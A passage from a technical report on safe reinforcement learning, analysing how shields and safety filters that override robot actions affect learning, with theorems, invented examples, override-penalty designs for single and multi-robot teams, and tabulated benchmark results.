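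The score is evaluated at the proposed action, and the advantage at the executed action. The score of the executed action is hard to define because projection sends whole regions of unsafe proposals to single points on the edge of the safe set, where the executed actions have no ordinary probability density. The proof replaces the projection with a smooth, invertible approximation that does not depend on $\theta$, so the score of its output equals the score of the proposal. The result for the real projection follows as the smoothing shrinks to zero.

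Gros and colleagues' formula settles part of the disagreement over which action to record. It allows the critic to be trained on executed actions, as long as the policy update still uses the proposed action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for training the critic on executed actions, because otherwise it assigns outcomes to actions that the robot never applied.

A deterministic policy, which outputs one action instead of probabilities, needs a different correction. It improves by following the critic's slope. Suppose a robot proposes to drive towards a wall at 1 metre per second and the filter allows 0.2. Proposing a slightly different speed would not change the executed speed, so the slope in the forward direction should not influence the policy. Gros and colleagues multiply the slope by a matrix that removes the directions the filter has fixed and keeps the others,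 such as sideways motion. Without the matrix, the gradient is generally biased. If the filter fixes every direction, the matrix is zero and that step contributes nothing to the policy update.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) take a different approach for legged robots in *SafeExplorer*. A recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a designated region of states, and keeps control until the robot returns. Their theorem gives an unbiased gradient that omits the score on every step the controller handles but still counts the rewards that follow. The score can be omitted on those steps because the controller's behaviour does not depend on $\theta$, so it contributes no term when the return is differentiated. The theorem also covers any shield that reacts only to the state, but not one that checks the proposed action, like that of Alshiekh and colleagues, because the probability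 of an override then depends on the policy.

Daneshmand and colleagues also state that storing proposals on the controller's steps is coherent for off-policy Q-learning but biases an on-policy update. This is hard to reconcile with the result of Gros and colleagues. On a step that the controller handles, the outcome does not depend on the proposal. If the proposal comes from the current policy, its score therefore averages to zero whatever happens next, so storing it adds noise to the gradient but no bias. Storing executed actions does bias an on-policy update, as the three-move example showed.

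### Which learners ignore an override

A designer might want an agent to take overrides into account, for example to stop relying on a route where the shield keeps stopping it, or to learn as if there were no overrides, because the shield will later be removed. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves which standard algorithms take overrides into account and which learn as if there were none.

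A modified-action Markov decision process extends the single-agent model of states, actions, transitions and rewards with a function, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$. This function gives the probability that the environment receives action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without overrides, it equals $\pi(a \mid s)$. The agent supplies a policy and then observes the executed action, so its tuple is the safe action tuple.

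The theorems concern four kinds of learner:

- Q-learning updates towards the value of the best next action according to its own table.
- Virtual Sarsa updates towards the value of a next action drawn from the agent's policy, whether or not the environment receives that action.
- Empirical Sarsa updates towards the value of the next action that the environment actually receives.
- Direct reward maximization compares whole policies by the total reward they earn. Evolution strategies, which vary a policy at random and keep the changes that pay, work this way.

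Without overrides, all four aim at the same optimal policy. An invented example shows how they separate. A robot at a fork can take a long route worth 5 or a short route to a crossing. At the crossing, "go" is worth 10, "creep" 6 and "brake" 0. The shield replaces "go" with "brake" nine times out of ten and leaves everything else alone. Proposing "go" therefore earns 1 on average. According to the theorems, the learners end up as follows:

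| Learner | Route | Proposal at the crossing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | short | go | 1 |
| Virtual Sarsa | short | go | 1 |
| Empirical Sarsa | long | go | 5 |
| Direct reward maximization | short | creep | 6 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be optimal without overrides. The learner values "go" at 10 because it earns a reward of 10 on the rare occasions when it is executed. The nine overrides, in which "brake" was executed instead, count as evidence about "brake". Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy, so this distinction does not predict whether an algorithm adapts to overrides.

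Empirical Sarsa only partly adapts to interventions. It learns that "brake" usually follows at the crossing, so it gives the short route a value of 1 and avoids it. If it reaches the crossing anyway, it still proposes "go", because its estimate for "go" assumes that the environment will receive that action. Empirical Sarsa converges to the solution of its equations if there is one, but there may be none. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, the environment replaces an action only if the policy chooses it with probability 1. The action looks best as long as its probability is below 1, but another action looks better once it reaches 1.

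Only direct reward maximization finds the policy that is best with the overrides in place. It doesn't use the structure of the environment, which usually makes learning much slower. Langlois and Everitt report that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, behaves differently from all four, but they don't determine its exact behaviour. Their theorems therefore don't establish what PPO and related methods do when they record executed actions.

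Recording the proposal changes the result for Q-learning. The robot then estimates 1 for "go", 6 for "creep" and 0 for "brake", so it takes the short route, creeps across and earns 6, as it would under direct reward maximization. The override has become part of the environment's transitions, like a slippery floor. Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only if the override depends on the action selected in the current state. An ordinary shield meets this condition because it checks one proposal in one state, but a supervisor that inspects the whole policy does not.

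Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, train their critic to estimate the value of proposed actions, using the next proposed action in its updates. They argue against a common mixture in which the critic learns from executed actions but the actor searches for the proposal with the highest value. Whenever the filter intervenes, the actor then relies on the critic's estimate for an action the critic was not trained on. The mixture also slowed their training about sixfold, because the updates required solving the filter's optimization problem for every next action.

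### Actions the shield never executes

The convergence theorems for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa require the environment to receive every action in every state infinitely often. A shield is designed to prevent this. Random exploration by the agent does not guarantee that the condition holds, because the shield also overrides exploratory proposals.

Suppose the shield at the crossing replaces "go" every time instead of nine times out of ten. As with the blocked collision in the corridor, a Q-learner that records executed actions never updates its entry for "go". If the entry started at 0, the robot learns to creep and earns 6. If it started at 20, the robot proposes "go" forever, brakes every time and earns 0. It also gives the crossing a value of 20, since Q-learning values a state by its highest entry. This error spreads to every state that leads there, and more training does not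 correct it. Starting the entry at 0 does not prevent the problem in a task where every step has a negative reward, because 0 is then higher than the value of every action the robot has tried.

While the shield stays on, a simple remedy is to let the learner choose only among safe actions, both when it acts and when it computes the value of the next state, as Gros and colleagues do. The entry for "go" then no longer matters. This also works better than letting the learner pick freely and projecting its choice onto the safe set. Suppose speeds up to 0.5 are safe, and the learned value has a high peak at 0.8 and a lower one at 0.2. Projection turns 0.8 into 0.5, which may lie in the dip between the peaks, whereas the best safe speed is 0.2. The peak at 0.8 may also be an error, since the learner has no data on actions outside the safe set.

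A neural network does not keep a separate entry for each action, so it extrapolates to actions missing from its training data. A critic trained only on speeds between 0 and 0.5 metres per second, with values that rise steadily from 0 to 5, may well assign a value of about 10 to a speed of 1 metre per second, although the robot would hit a wall at that speed. The actor then proposes 1 metre per second, and the filter reduces it. Only the reduced speed is recorded, so nothing in the training data corrects the proposal.

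*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes the same gap in a critic that estimates safety instead of reward. The critic is trained on data from a policy optimized only for safety, which might never touch a bag that the robot is supposed to move. In operation, however, the filter has to evaluate actions such as dragging the bag along the table, which are probably missing from the critic's training data.

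The theorem for Q-learning guarantees a policy that is optimal after the shield is removed, but only if the actions the shield would block are executed again and again during training. A strict shield prevents this, so the values of those actions stay unknown, while a shield that lets some of them through permits some collisions.

Recording proposals gives each blocked proposal the value of its replacement, which is the wrong value for acting without the shield. At the crossing that value is 0, so the robot still has reason to avoid "go" when the shield is off. In the corridor it can be 10. If orange always proposes left from cell 3, blue earns 10 in cell 2 whether it proposes left or right. Blue therefore has no reason to prefer left, even though proposing right causes a collision without the shield.

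Daneshmand and colleagues prove a bound that shows how little a shielded return can reveal. Let $\beta$ be the (discounted) share of time that the policy would spend outside the safe region if it ran alone, and $r_{\max}$ the largest possible reward in absolute terms. The returns with and without the recovery controller then differ by at most

$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is informative only if $\beta$ is below 1%, because at higher values it exceeds the largest possible difference between two policies. $\beta$ also cannot be observed during training, because the controller takes over as soon as the robot leaves the region.

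### What to feed a central critic

The theorems above concern a single agent. The extension to teams in this report is an inference from those theorems and the definition of a joint shield.

Blue is in cell 4 and orange is in cell 5, and both robots receive every reward that either earns. Orange proposes right 60% of the time, which takes it to cell 6 and earns 10. The rest of the time it proposes left, and the shield makes it stay, for a reward of 0. In a second corridor, orange always proposes right, but its wheels slip 40% of the time and leave it in cell 5. In both corridors, blue always stays, and the reward is 10 on 60% of steps and 0 on the others. The table shows the immediate reward that three kinds of critic would learn.

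| Actions given to the critic | Orange's wheels slip | The shield overrides orange |
|---|---|---|
| Blue's own | stay: 6 | stay: 6 |
| All executed | (stay, right): 6 | (stay, right): 10; (stay, stay): 0 |
| All proposed | (stay, right): 6 | (stay, right): 10; (stay, left): 0 |

An independent critic cannot distinguish the override from chance. Blue's proposed and executed actions are the same, so it makes no difference which one blue records. If orange later proposes left only 10% of the time, the estimate for "stay" drifts from 6 to 9, and nothing in blue's data explains the change. Both central critics distinguish the two corridors, and their estimates stay the same when orange's behavior changes.

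A central critic that is given executed actions receives the same input, (stay, stay), whether orange chose to stay or the shield stopped it from moving left. It can predict the immediate result from this input, but it cannot attribute that result to orange's proposal. A central critic that is given proposed actions receives (stay, stay) in the first case and (stay, left) in the second, although it learns the same value for both unless the designer adds a penalty. It can predict an override only if it also receives everything the shield uses to decide, including the shield's memory if it has one, as the water tank shield does.

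Recording executed actions also leaves gaps in the data that are easy to overlook. When the robots stand side by side, the shield blocks three of the nine joint actions. Each robot still executes all three of its moves, since (left, left) and (right, right) are allowed. An independent learner's table can therefore be full, with plenty of data behind every entry, even though no robot has experienced a collision. Only a table of joint actions shows which combinations are missing.

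For on-policy training, Gros and colleagues' formula carries over if each robot's score uses its own proposal $a_i$ and observation $o_i$:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\; A(s, \phi(s,a))\big]$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is the shield's output, and $J$ is the team's shared return. Either central critic can supply the advantage, because a joint proposal has the same value as the joint action the shield turns it into. An independent critic that estimates the value of a robot's own proposals also gives the right gradient on average, but only while its estimates keep up with the teammates' changing policies.

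The choice matters more for methods that use the critic to estimate what would have happened if one robot had acted differently. Suppose the shield has just replaced (stay, left) with (stay, stay), and the method considers a move to the right for blue. A critic trained on executed actions has to evaluate (right, stay), which the shield has always blocked, so its estimate is a guess. A critic trained on proposed actions has to evaluate (right, left). The team may have proposed that combination many times, but the resulting data describe what happened after the shield's correction, not the collision.

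## Penalties for overridden actions and whom they charge

If the learning tuple records the proposed action and the reward ignores the override, an agent has no incentive to propose a safe action rather than an unsafe one that the shield would replace with it. An override penalty adds that incentive, and its form determines whether the agent can learn to return to safe proposals. In a team, the designer also has to choose which agents to penalize when two proposals are unsafe only in combination.

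### Different proposals, same result

Suppose a robot chooses its speed. Speeds up to 1 metre per second are safe, and a safety filter projects anything higher down to 1. Proposals of 1.2, 3 and 10 all execute as 1, lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. Because of this action aliasing, a critic that values proposals gives all three the same value. The critic's slope is therefore zero above 1, so an actor that proposes 3 and follows the slope stays at 3 instead of moving back towards the safe speeds.

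The table shows what different override penalties, each with a weight of 1, would add.

| Penalty | Cost of proposing 1.2 | 3 | 10 | Slope at these proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Distance to the executed action | 0.2 | 2 | 9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Squared distance | 0.04 | 4 | 81 | 0.4, 4, 18 |

A constant penalty lowers the plateau but leaves it flat. The value now drops once the proposed speed passes the limit of 1, but the agent can detect the drop only if it tries proposals on both sides of the limit. If its proposals scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.5, about a third of them are safe when the mean is 1.2, but only about 3 in 100,000 are when the mean is 3. The other two penalties make the value slope at any distance above the limit. With the squared penalty, the slope is steep far from the limit and almost level close to it.

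*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) covers constant and proportional penalties with one general formula, which subtracts a weighted function of the correction from the reward. Unlike penalizing accidents, penalizing corrections gives the agent feedback on an unsafe proposal before anything has gone wrong, and the size of the correction shows how unsafe the proposal was. The paper also states that an optimal policy would never propose an action that the filter corrects. For a single agent, this is because proposing the executed action directly has the same result and avoids the penalty. In principle, then, the penalty does not lower the best return the agent can reach. The argument assumes that the agent can propose exactly the action it wants and that no other agent's proposal affects the correction.

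Kushwaha and Biron measured a flat critic on CartPole, in which a simulated cart must balance a pole. Without an override penalty, 4 of 10 runs never learned. Their returns stayed at 32 or below, while the successful runs reached about 136. In one of the failed runs, 55% of the possible proposals led to the same executed action. The learned value varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run. All four failed runs recovered with a squared-distance penalty weighted at 0.3, but one recovered only partially when the weight was 1.

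### A filter in the environment or in the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) compares two ways to combine a projecting filter with an actor-critic learner. If the designer treats the filter as part of the environment, the critic learns the value of proposed actions, and the learning algorithm needs no change. If the designer treats the filter as the last layer of the policy, the critic learns the value of executed actions only, and the actor's update has to backpropagate the critic's gradient through the filter's optimization problem.

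Their first theorem is that the two versions have the same optimal values. In both, a state leads to a proposal, the proposal to an executed action, and the executed action to a reward and a next state. The versions differ only in where the policy ends and the environment begins, so a given policy earns the same return in either. A policy of safe actions cannot do better in the second version, because the agent could propose the same actions in the first and the filter would let them through.

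The theorem concerns the best policy, so the two versions can still learn differently. They learn identically if the policy is stochastic and its advantages come from a state-value critic, because that critic never receives an action and, by the result of Gros and colleagues, the policy update scores the proposed action in both versions. Deterministic policies usually rely on an action-value critic, and for them aliasing harms learning in two different places.

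When the filter is part of the environment, it maps all unsafe proposals lying directly outward from a point on the safe set's boundary to that point, so an accurate critic gives them all the same value. At a corner of the safe set, the filter maps a wedge of proposals to one action, so the critic's value is constant across the wedge.

With the filter in the policy, the critic is not flat, but the filter's own derivative removes the information. This derivative is the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the executed action responds to small changes in the proposal. It is the same matrix with which Gros and colleagues correct the gradient of a deterministic policy. If the constraints are flat surfaces, it is

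$$M = N N^\top,$$

where the columns of $N$ are the directions that the active constraints leave free. On the number line, $M$ is zero for every proposal above 1. The corrected gradient is unbiased, but it contains no push back towards the safe set, because small changes to an unsafe proposal in that direction make no difference to the return. Markgraf and colleagues call such a Jacobian rank-deficient.

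They expect aliasing to do more harm in the policy than in the environment. The Jacobian deletes the direction at every override, but a critic is a neural network fitted to samples, so its errors may leave some slope where the true value is flat. This slope can point either way, so it helps only by chance, and almost none was left in Kushwaha and Biron's stalled runs.

The remedy also depends on where the filter sits. With the filter in the environment, designers subtract $w\lVert a - \tilde a\rVert^2$ from the reward, where $a$ is the proposed action, $\tilde a$ the executed one and $w$ the weight. The critic's estimates then include future penalties, so the agent also learns to avoid states in which overrides become frequent. With the filter in the policy, this penalty does not help, because the update still passes through $M$. Earlier work instead adds each sample's squared distance to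 the policy's training loss. This loss does not account for later overrides, and it can move a proposed action to the edge of the safe set but not into the interior.

Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, $Q_{\text{pen}}$, a second network that learns the discounted sum of future penalties for each proposal. The update for a deterministic policy becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\, M\, \nabla_{\tilde a} Q(s,\tilde a)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\, \nabla_{a} Q_{\text{pen}}(s,a)\big].$$

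The second term bypasses the filter, so $M$ cannot delete it.

### What the penalties did on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested the remedies on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, holding a quadrotor in place, steering a point robot around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained deterministic policies with TD3 and stochastic ones with A2C, seven runs per setting, and tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives the mean returns for TD3, where values closer to zero are better. For the remedies, it gives the return at the best of the four weights, with that weight in brackets.

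| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, per-sample loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 (0.1) | −10.5 | −8.1 (0.1) | −7.5 (2) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 (2) | −66.3 | −49.3 (2) | −44.3 (2) |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 (0.5) | −51.3 | −26.1 (0.5) | −31.0 (0.5) |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 (0.1) | −26.5 | −13.6 (1) | −12.6 (2) |

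Without a remedy, the policy version did much worse on three tasks, as the theory predicts, and some of its runs did not converge. Both of its remedies helped on every task. The per-sample loss did best on navigation, where the shortest safe path runs close to the obstacles and the best action tends to lie on the edge of the safe set. The penalty critic did better on the other tasks, where the best action is often in the interior. But differentiating through the filter made training about 3.5 to 12.5 times slower.

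These comparisons somewhat favor the remedies, since each remedy's result was selected from four weights, while the unmodified versions were tried only once. The results also vary widely, and the quadrotor's −42.8 has a standard deviation of 11.8.

The reward penalty had mixed results. On the quadrotor, a weight of 2 cut the average number of overrides from 194 to 46 and improved the return. The pendulum agent rarely triggered the filter even without a penalty, and a weight of 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5. On the energy task, weights of 1 and 2 eliminated overrides, but the returns of −23.1 and −20.9 were worse than without a penalty, so fewer overrides are not evidence of a better policy.

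A2C was even more sensitive to the weight. On the pendulum, it returned −177.1 without a penalty, −24.6 with a weight of 0.5 and −156.4 with a weight of 2. On navigation, the return fell with every increase in the weight, from −19.5 without a penalty to −56.1 with a weight of 2, and the average number of overrides rose from 57 to 100. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor navigation results to the difficulty of weighing the task against safety and to A2C's already strong performance there, but this does not explain why penalizing overrides would increase them.

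The A2C results for the energy task are hard to use. The reward penalty and the penalty critic should be equivalent for A2C, and their reported numbers match to the last digit on the other three tasks but differ on this one. The A2C figures for the per-sample loss are identical to those for TD3, which looks like a copying error.

### Two robots and one limit

In a team, the size of a correction can depend on every agent's proposed action. The following calculation is original. Two robots drive towards each other at speeds $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a joint filter requires $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$. If the sum exceeds 1, the nearest permitted pair of speeds lowers each robot's speed by half the excess. Each robot's penalty is the square of the change to its own speed.

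- Proposals (1, 0) pass, and nobody pays.
- Proposals (1, 1) become (0.5, 0.5), and each robot pays 0.25.
- Proposals (1, 3) become (−0.5, 1.5), and each robot pays 2.25. The first robot has to back up.

The first robot proposed 1 every time. Its charge is

$$c_1 = \tfrac14 \max(0,\; a_1 + a_2 - 1)^2,$$

which depends as much on its teammate's proposal as on its own. Suppose the first robot is an independent learner and its teammate is equally likely to propose 0, 1 or 3. The expected charge for proposing 1 is then 0.83. If the teammate learns to stop proposing 3 and picks evenly between 0 and 1, the charge falls to 0.125, and the first robot has done nothing to earn the discount. A central critic that receives both proposals can predict the charge exactly.

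The penalty is unfair even when it can be predicted. Its slope with respect to each robot's proposal is half the excess, so at (1, 3) the robot that proposed 1 gets the same push to slow down as the one that proposed 3. If both lower their proposals at the same rate, they reach (−0.5, 1.5), where the filter has nothing left to correct but the robot that first proposed 1 has learned to move backward.

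The single-agent argument that an optimal policy never triggers the filter can also fail here. Suppose each robot's reward is its own executed speed. While the filter is active, the first robot drives at $(1 + a_1 - a_2)/2$, so raising its proposal by 1 speeds it up by half a metre per second and slows its teammate by the same amount. Without a penalty, each robot does best by raising its proposal without limit. With a squared penalty of weight $w$, they stop when the excess reaches $1/w$. At $w = 1$, proposing (1, 1) is an equilibrium in which each robot drives at 0.5 and receives a penalty of 0.25. The first robot could avoid the penalty by proposing 0, but it would then stand still while the other drove at 1.

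Proposals of (0, 2) are also an equilibrium, so the penalty limits the total excess but does not determine which robot gives way. A penalty on the plain distance would eliminate the excess if its weight exceeded 1, because its slope does not shrink near the limit. If both robots receive the sum of their speeds as a shared reward, neither gains from exaggerating, and the single-agent argument applies to the team.

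### Who pays

In the corridor, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give a fixed penalty to each agent whose action the shield changed. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, penalize each vehicle in proportion to how much the filter changes its own next speed and steering angle. A designer could also penalize every agent for the team's total correction. This happens automatically if the team shares a single reward, because any penalty subtracted from it lowers every agent's reward.

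The next table applies the three rules to the two robots, first with the filter that splits the correction between them and then with one that corrects only the second robot. Each pair gives the first robot's penalty, then the second's.

| Filter corrects | Proposals | Executed | Fixed charge of 1 if changed | Own squared change | Team's total squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |
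| both | (1, 3) | (−0.5, 1.5) | 1, 1 | 2.25, 2.25 | 4.5, 4.5 |
| second only | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| second only | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | 0, 1 | 0, 9 | 9, 9 |

When the filter splits the correction, every rule penalizes the two robots equally. When it corrects only the second robot, neither individual rule penalizes the first, however much the first crowds its teammate. If the second robot proposes 1, its penalty is 0 when the first stands still and 1 when the first also proposes 1, so the second is penalized for the first's choice. The correction rule therefore matters at least as much as the penalty formula.

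Penalizing the whole team gives the first robot a reason to make room. But in a team of 20, it also penalizes the 18 robots that had no part in a conflict between the other two. An independent learner among those 18 cannot connect the penalty to anything it did, so the penalty is just noise in its reward. Neither ElSayed-Aly and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues test their rule against another, so the choice between the rules still rests on reasoning like this.

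A different filter can remove the dependence on a teammate's current proposal. In Xu and colleagues' design, every vehicle broadcasts its state and route. Each pair of vehicles calculates how close they would come if both braked to a stop, and splits the spare distance between them. Each vehicle's filter keeps it within its own share, whatever the other vehicle does at that step. In the two-robot example, equal shares would limit each robot to 0.5. The first robot's penalty for proposing 1 would then be 0.25 in all three cases, while the second robot's would be 0, 0.25 or 6.25, depending on its own proposal.

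But this filter also corrects (1, 0), which was safe. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter rejects combinations in which one vehicle uses more than its share and the other less. The loss was small in their simulated traffic. With the split filter, 1.20 vehicles per second reached their goals, against 1.21 with a central one, and in tests with up to 50 vehicles the average speed was at most 5% lower. The penalties still depend on the teammates' earlier actions, which determine how much spare distance there is to divide.

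Gadipudi and colleagues also split the constraint for each pair of robots in half and use the halves in a training penalty. But they centre the halves on the average of the two robots' filtered velocities, so each robot's limit still changes with its neighbour's filtered velocity.

Some designers apply a similar penalty without running a filter, by checking whether the proposed actions would violate the barrier condition and converting any violation into a negative reward. Xu and colleagues do this in pre-training, where they penalize both vehicles involved in a violation but count only each vehicle's worst one. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) instead averages a vehicle's penalties over all pairs that include it. If a vehicle has ten neighbours and a violation with only one of them, penalized at −1, it receives −1 under the first rule and −0.1 under the second. Averaging therefore weakens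 the signal in dense traffic, where violations are most likely.

### When the penalty outweighs the task

A large enough penalty can make doing nothing the most attractive policy. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues raised the collision penalty for unshielded independent Q-learners on four grid maps. On two maps, the agents stopped trying to reach their targets, and even the largest penalties did not guarantee that collisions would stop. For a team without a shield, *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* started the penalty for unsafe behaviour at 100 and doubled it until the safety rate began to fall. Past a certain point, then, a heavier penalty can reduce safety as well as performance. Kushwaha and Biron found that a tenfold penalty on violations cut returns on simulated quadrotors by 44% to 61%.

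These penalties punish violations, which an agent can avoid only by behaving differently. An override penalty ought to be milder, because the agent can avoid it by proposing what the filter would have executed anyway, but exploration makes that harder. Another original calculation shows this for a robot whose reward is its executed speed, with a speed limit of 1 and a squared override penalty. If the robot can propose an exact speed, the best proposal is 1 whatever the penalty's weight. If its proposals scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best mean is 1.05 with a weight of 1, 0.50 with a weight of 10 and 0.03 with a weight of 100. At a weight of 100 the robot hardly moves, because a higher mean would bring more penalties for random proposals above the limit. The best mean returns to 1 only if the scatter shrinks during training.

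One option is to penalize the policy's mean rather than its random samples. Markgraf and colleagues' per-sample loss does this for A2C by comparing the mean with its projection. On the pendulum, the return stayed between −7.1 and −8.0 at all four weights, while with the reward penalty it ranged from −24.6 to −156.4. On navigation, however, the loss still lowered the return at every weight.

Another option is to cap the penalty. In *CBF-RL* (2025), the override penalty grows with the distance between the proposed and the safe action but never falls below −1, so it cannot overwhelm the task reward in a single step. Xu and colleagues and *Beyond Safety Filtering* cap their barrier penalties similarly. However, a cap brings back some of the aliasing, because far from the safe set the penalty is almost as flat as a constant one. For example, if the penalty is $e^{-d^2} - 1$, where $d$ is the distance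 to the executed action, the magnitude of its slope is 0.38, 0.07 and practically zero for the proposals of 1.2, 3 and 10 on the number line.

Xu and colleagues' experiment shows that an override penalty need not bring a team to a halt. They fine-tuned policies under the filter with a penalty proportional to each vehicle's correction. Afterwards the filter changed 6.1% of actions instead of 13.7%, and the number of vehicles that reached their goals, measured with the filter off, rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second. They included no setting with the filter but without the penalty, so the experiment cannot separate the penalty's effect from that of training under the filter.

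## Single-robot experiments on recorded actions and penalties

Experiments on a single robot can test two predictions from the theory. Recording executed actions should harm on-policy learners but make little difference to off-policy ones. An override penalty should help where action aliasing has left the learner with no signal for how to improve. The shield stays on during evaluation unless stated otherwise, so differences in score come from how the agents learned.

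### Four learning tuples on two balancing tasks

Krasowski and colleagues compared all four learning tuples in an early benchmark with two simulated tasks. In one, a motor has to keep a pendulum upright. In the other, a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane has to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. Within each task, every shield used the same set of safe states.

The experiments used five learners, with ten runs per setting. Two were versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with discrete actions. The other three were the off-policy learners TD3, soft actor-critic (SAC) and DQN. SAC rewards its policy for staying random, and DQN is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table.

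The table gives the average reward of the trained quadrotor policies (closer to zero is better) and, in brackets, how often the shield overrode them. Replacement here means substituting a random safe action, and the penalty is a constant.

| Learner and shield | Naive | Penalty | Safe action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO continuous, replacement | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
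| PPO continuous, projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) | −0.44 (68%) | −0.39 (57%) |
| PPO discrete, replacement | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| PPO discrete, projection | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.44 (74%) | −0.35 (16%) |
| TD3, replacement | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| TD3, projection | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.21 (28%) | −0.21 (28%) |
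| SAC, replacement | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.16 (5%) |
| SAC, projection | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.20 (49%) |
| DQN, replacement | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.07 (1%) | −0.07 (0%) |
| DQN, projection | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.05 (0%) |

The safe action tuple gave PPO its worst score in all four rows, and the shield ended up overriding at least two thirds of its actions. Adding the executed action to the penalty tuple, as in the "both" column, also worsened PPO's score in every row. For the off-policy learners, the choice of tuple changed the score by at most 0.04.

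The pendulum results are more extreme. Continuous PPO with projection scored −1.14 with the safe action tuple, and the shield overrode 76% of its actions. With the other three tuples, it scored −0.06 or −0.07 and needed no overrides.

The penalty improved the average score over the five learners from −0.18 to −0.16 with replacement and from −0.24 to −0.21 with projection, so Krasowski and colleagues recommend it. But most of the gain comes from PPO, and continuous PPO with projection did slightly worse with the penalty. PPO's scores have standard deviations of around 0.1, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

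They also conclude from the training curves, averaged over all five learners, that recording executed actions helps under projection and hurts under replacement. The finished policies' scores support the claim about projection only for the off-policy learners. Under projection, TD3, SAC and DQN all gained a little from the safe action tuple, while both versions of PPO lost at least 0.10.

### Why the executed action misleads PPO

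Krasowski and colleagues attribute the damage to the fact that PPO is on-policy. An invented example shows how large the error can become. Suppose a robot's proposed speeds follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu = 3$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$, and the filter cuts nearly all of them to 1. The score for the mean is

$$\frac{a - \mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

A typical proposal lies 0.5 away from the mean, so its score is 2 or −2. The executed speed of 1 has a score of −8. If the tuple records executed actions, an overridden step therefore has four times as much weight in the policy update as an ordinary one. The scores of overridden steps also all have the same sign, so they don't cancel on average as the scores of ordinary proposals do.

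As in the three-move example, if the outcome is worse than the critic's estimate, the update pushes the policy further into the unsafe range, and the shield then overrides even more actions. PPO limits how much each update can change the probabilities, which slows this drift but does not reverse it. Such drift would explain why the shield overrode most of PPO's actions in the benchmark.

TD3 and SAC avoid the problem because their actors don't use the scores of stored actions. Both algorithms update the actor using the critic's estimates for newly proposed actions, so a stored action affects the policy only through what the critic has learned. DQN has no separate actor.

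### Random replacement against the nearest safe action

With the naive tuple, replacement did better than projection for every learner except continuous PPO. The override rates differed even more, with the shield overriding SAC on 5% of steps under replacement and 52% under projection.

Krasowski and colleagues observed that projecting a proposed action to the edge of the safe set often leaves few safe actions at the next step, so a short run of unsafe proposals can trap the agent where almost any action it proposes is unsafe. A random safe action is more likely to lead away from the edge. Projection also sometimes failed because small numerical errors left its optimization problem without a solution.

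With masking, TD3 got its best score (−0.16), DQN got its worst (−0.15), and continuous PPO scored −0.43. For continuous actions, masking fits a box centred on the middle of the action range inside the safe set, so it can exclude many safe actions.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar advantage for large, late corrections. The team trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. One shield type let a backup controller take over at the last moment, and another made the smallest correction that kept the system safe. In docking tests with the shield off, PPO agents trained with the backup controller generally reached high returns sooner, although those trained with small corrections started docking successfully earlier. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that small corrections restrict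 exploration and produce many near-duplicate samples.

The advantage of replacement has had little further testing. The later comparisons by Markgraf and colleagues and by Kushwaha and Biron used only filters that make the smallest correction. The advantage may not hold for tasks such as driving through a narrow gap, where the best safe action lies on the edge of the safe set and a random one would lose the progress made in approaching the gap.

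### A drone with a filter that plans ahead

*Safety Filtering While Training* moved from balancing to a harder flying task. A simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, has five seconds to fly a figure-eight. The permitted area is 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would leave it. The drone earns up to 1 point per step, and up to 250 per flight, for staying close to a moving reference point. The learner is PPO, and its tuples always contain the proposed action.

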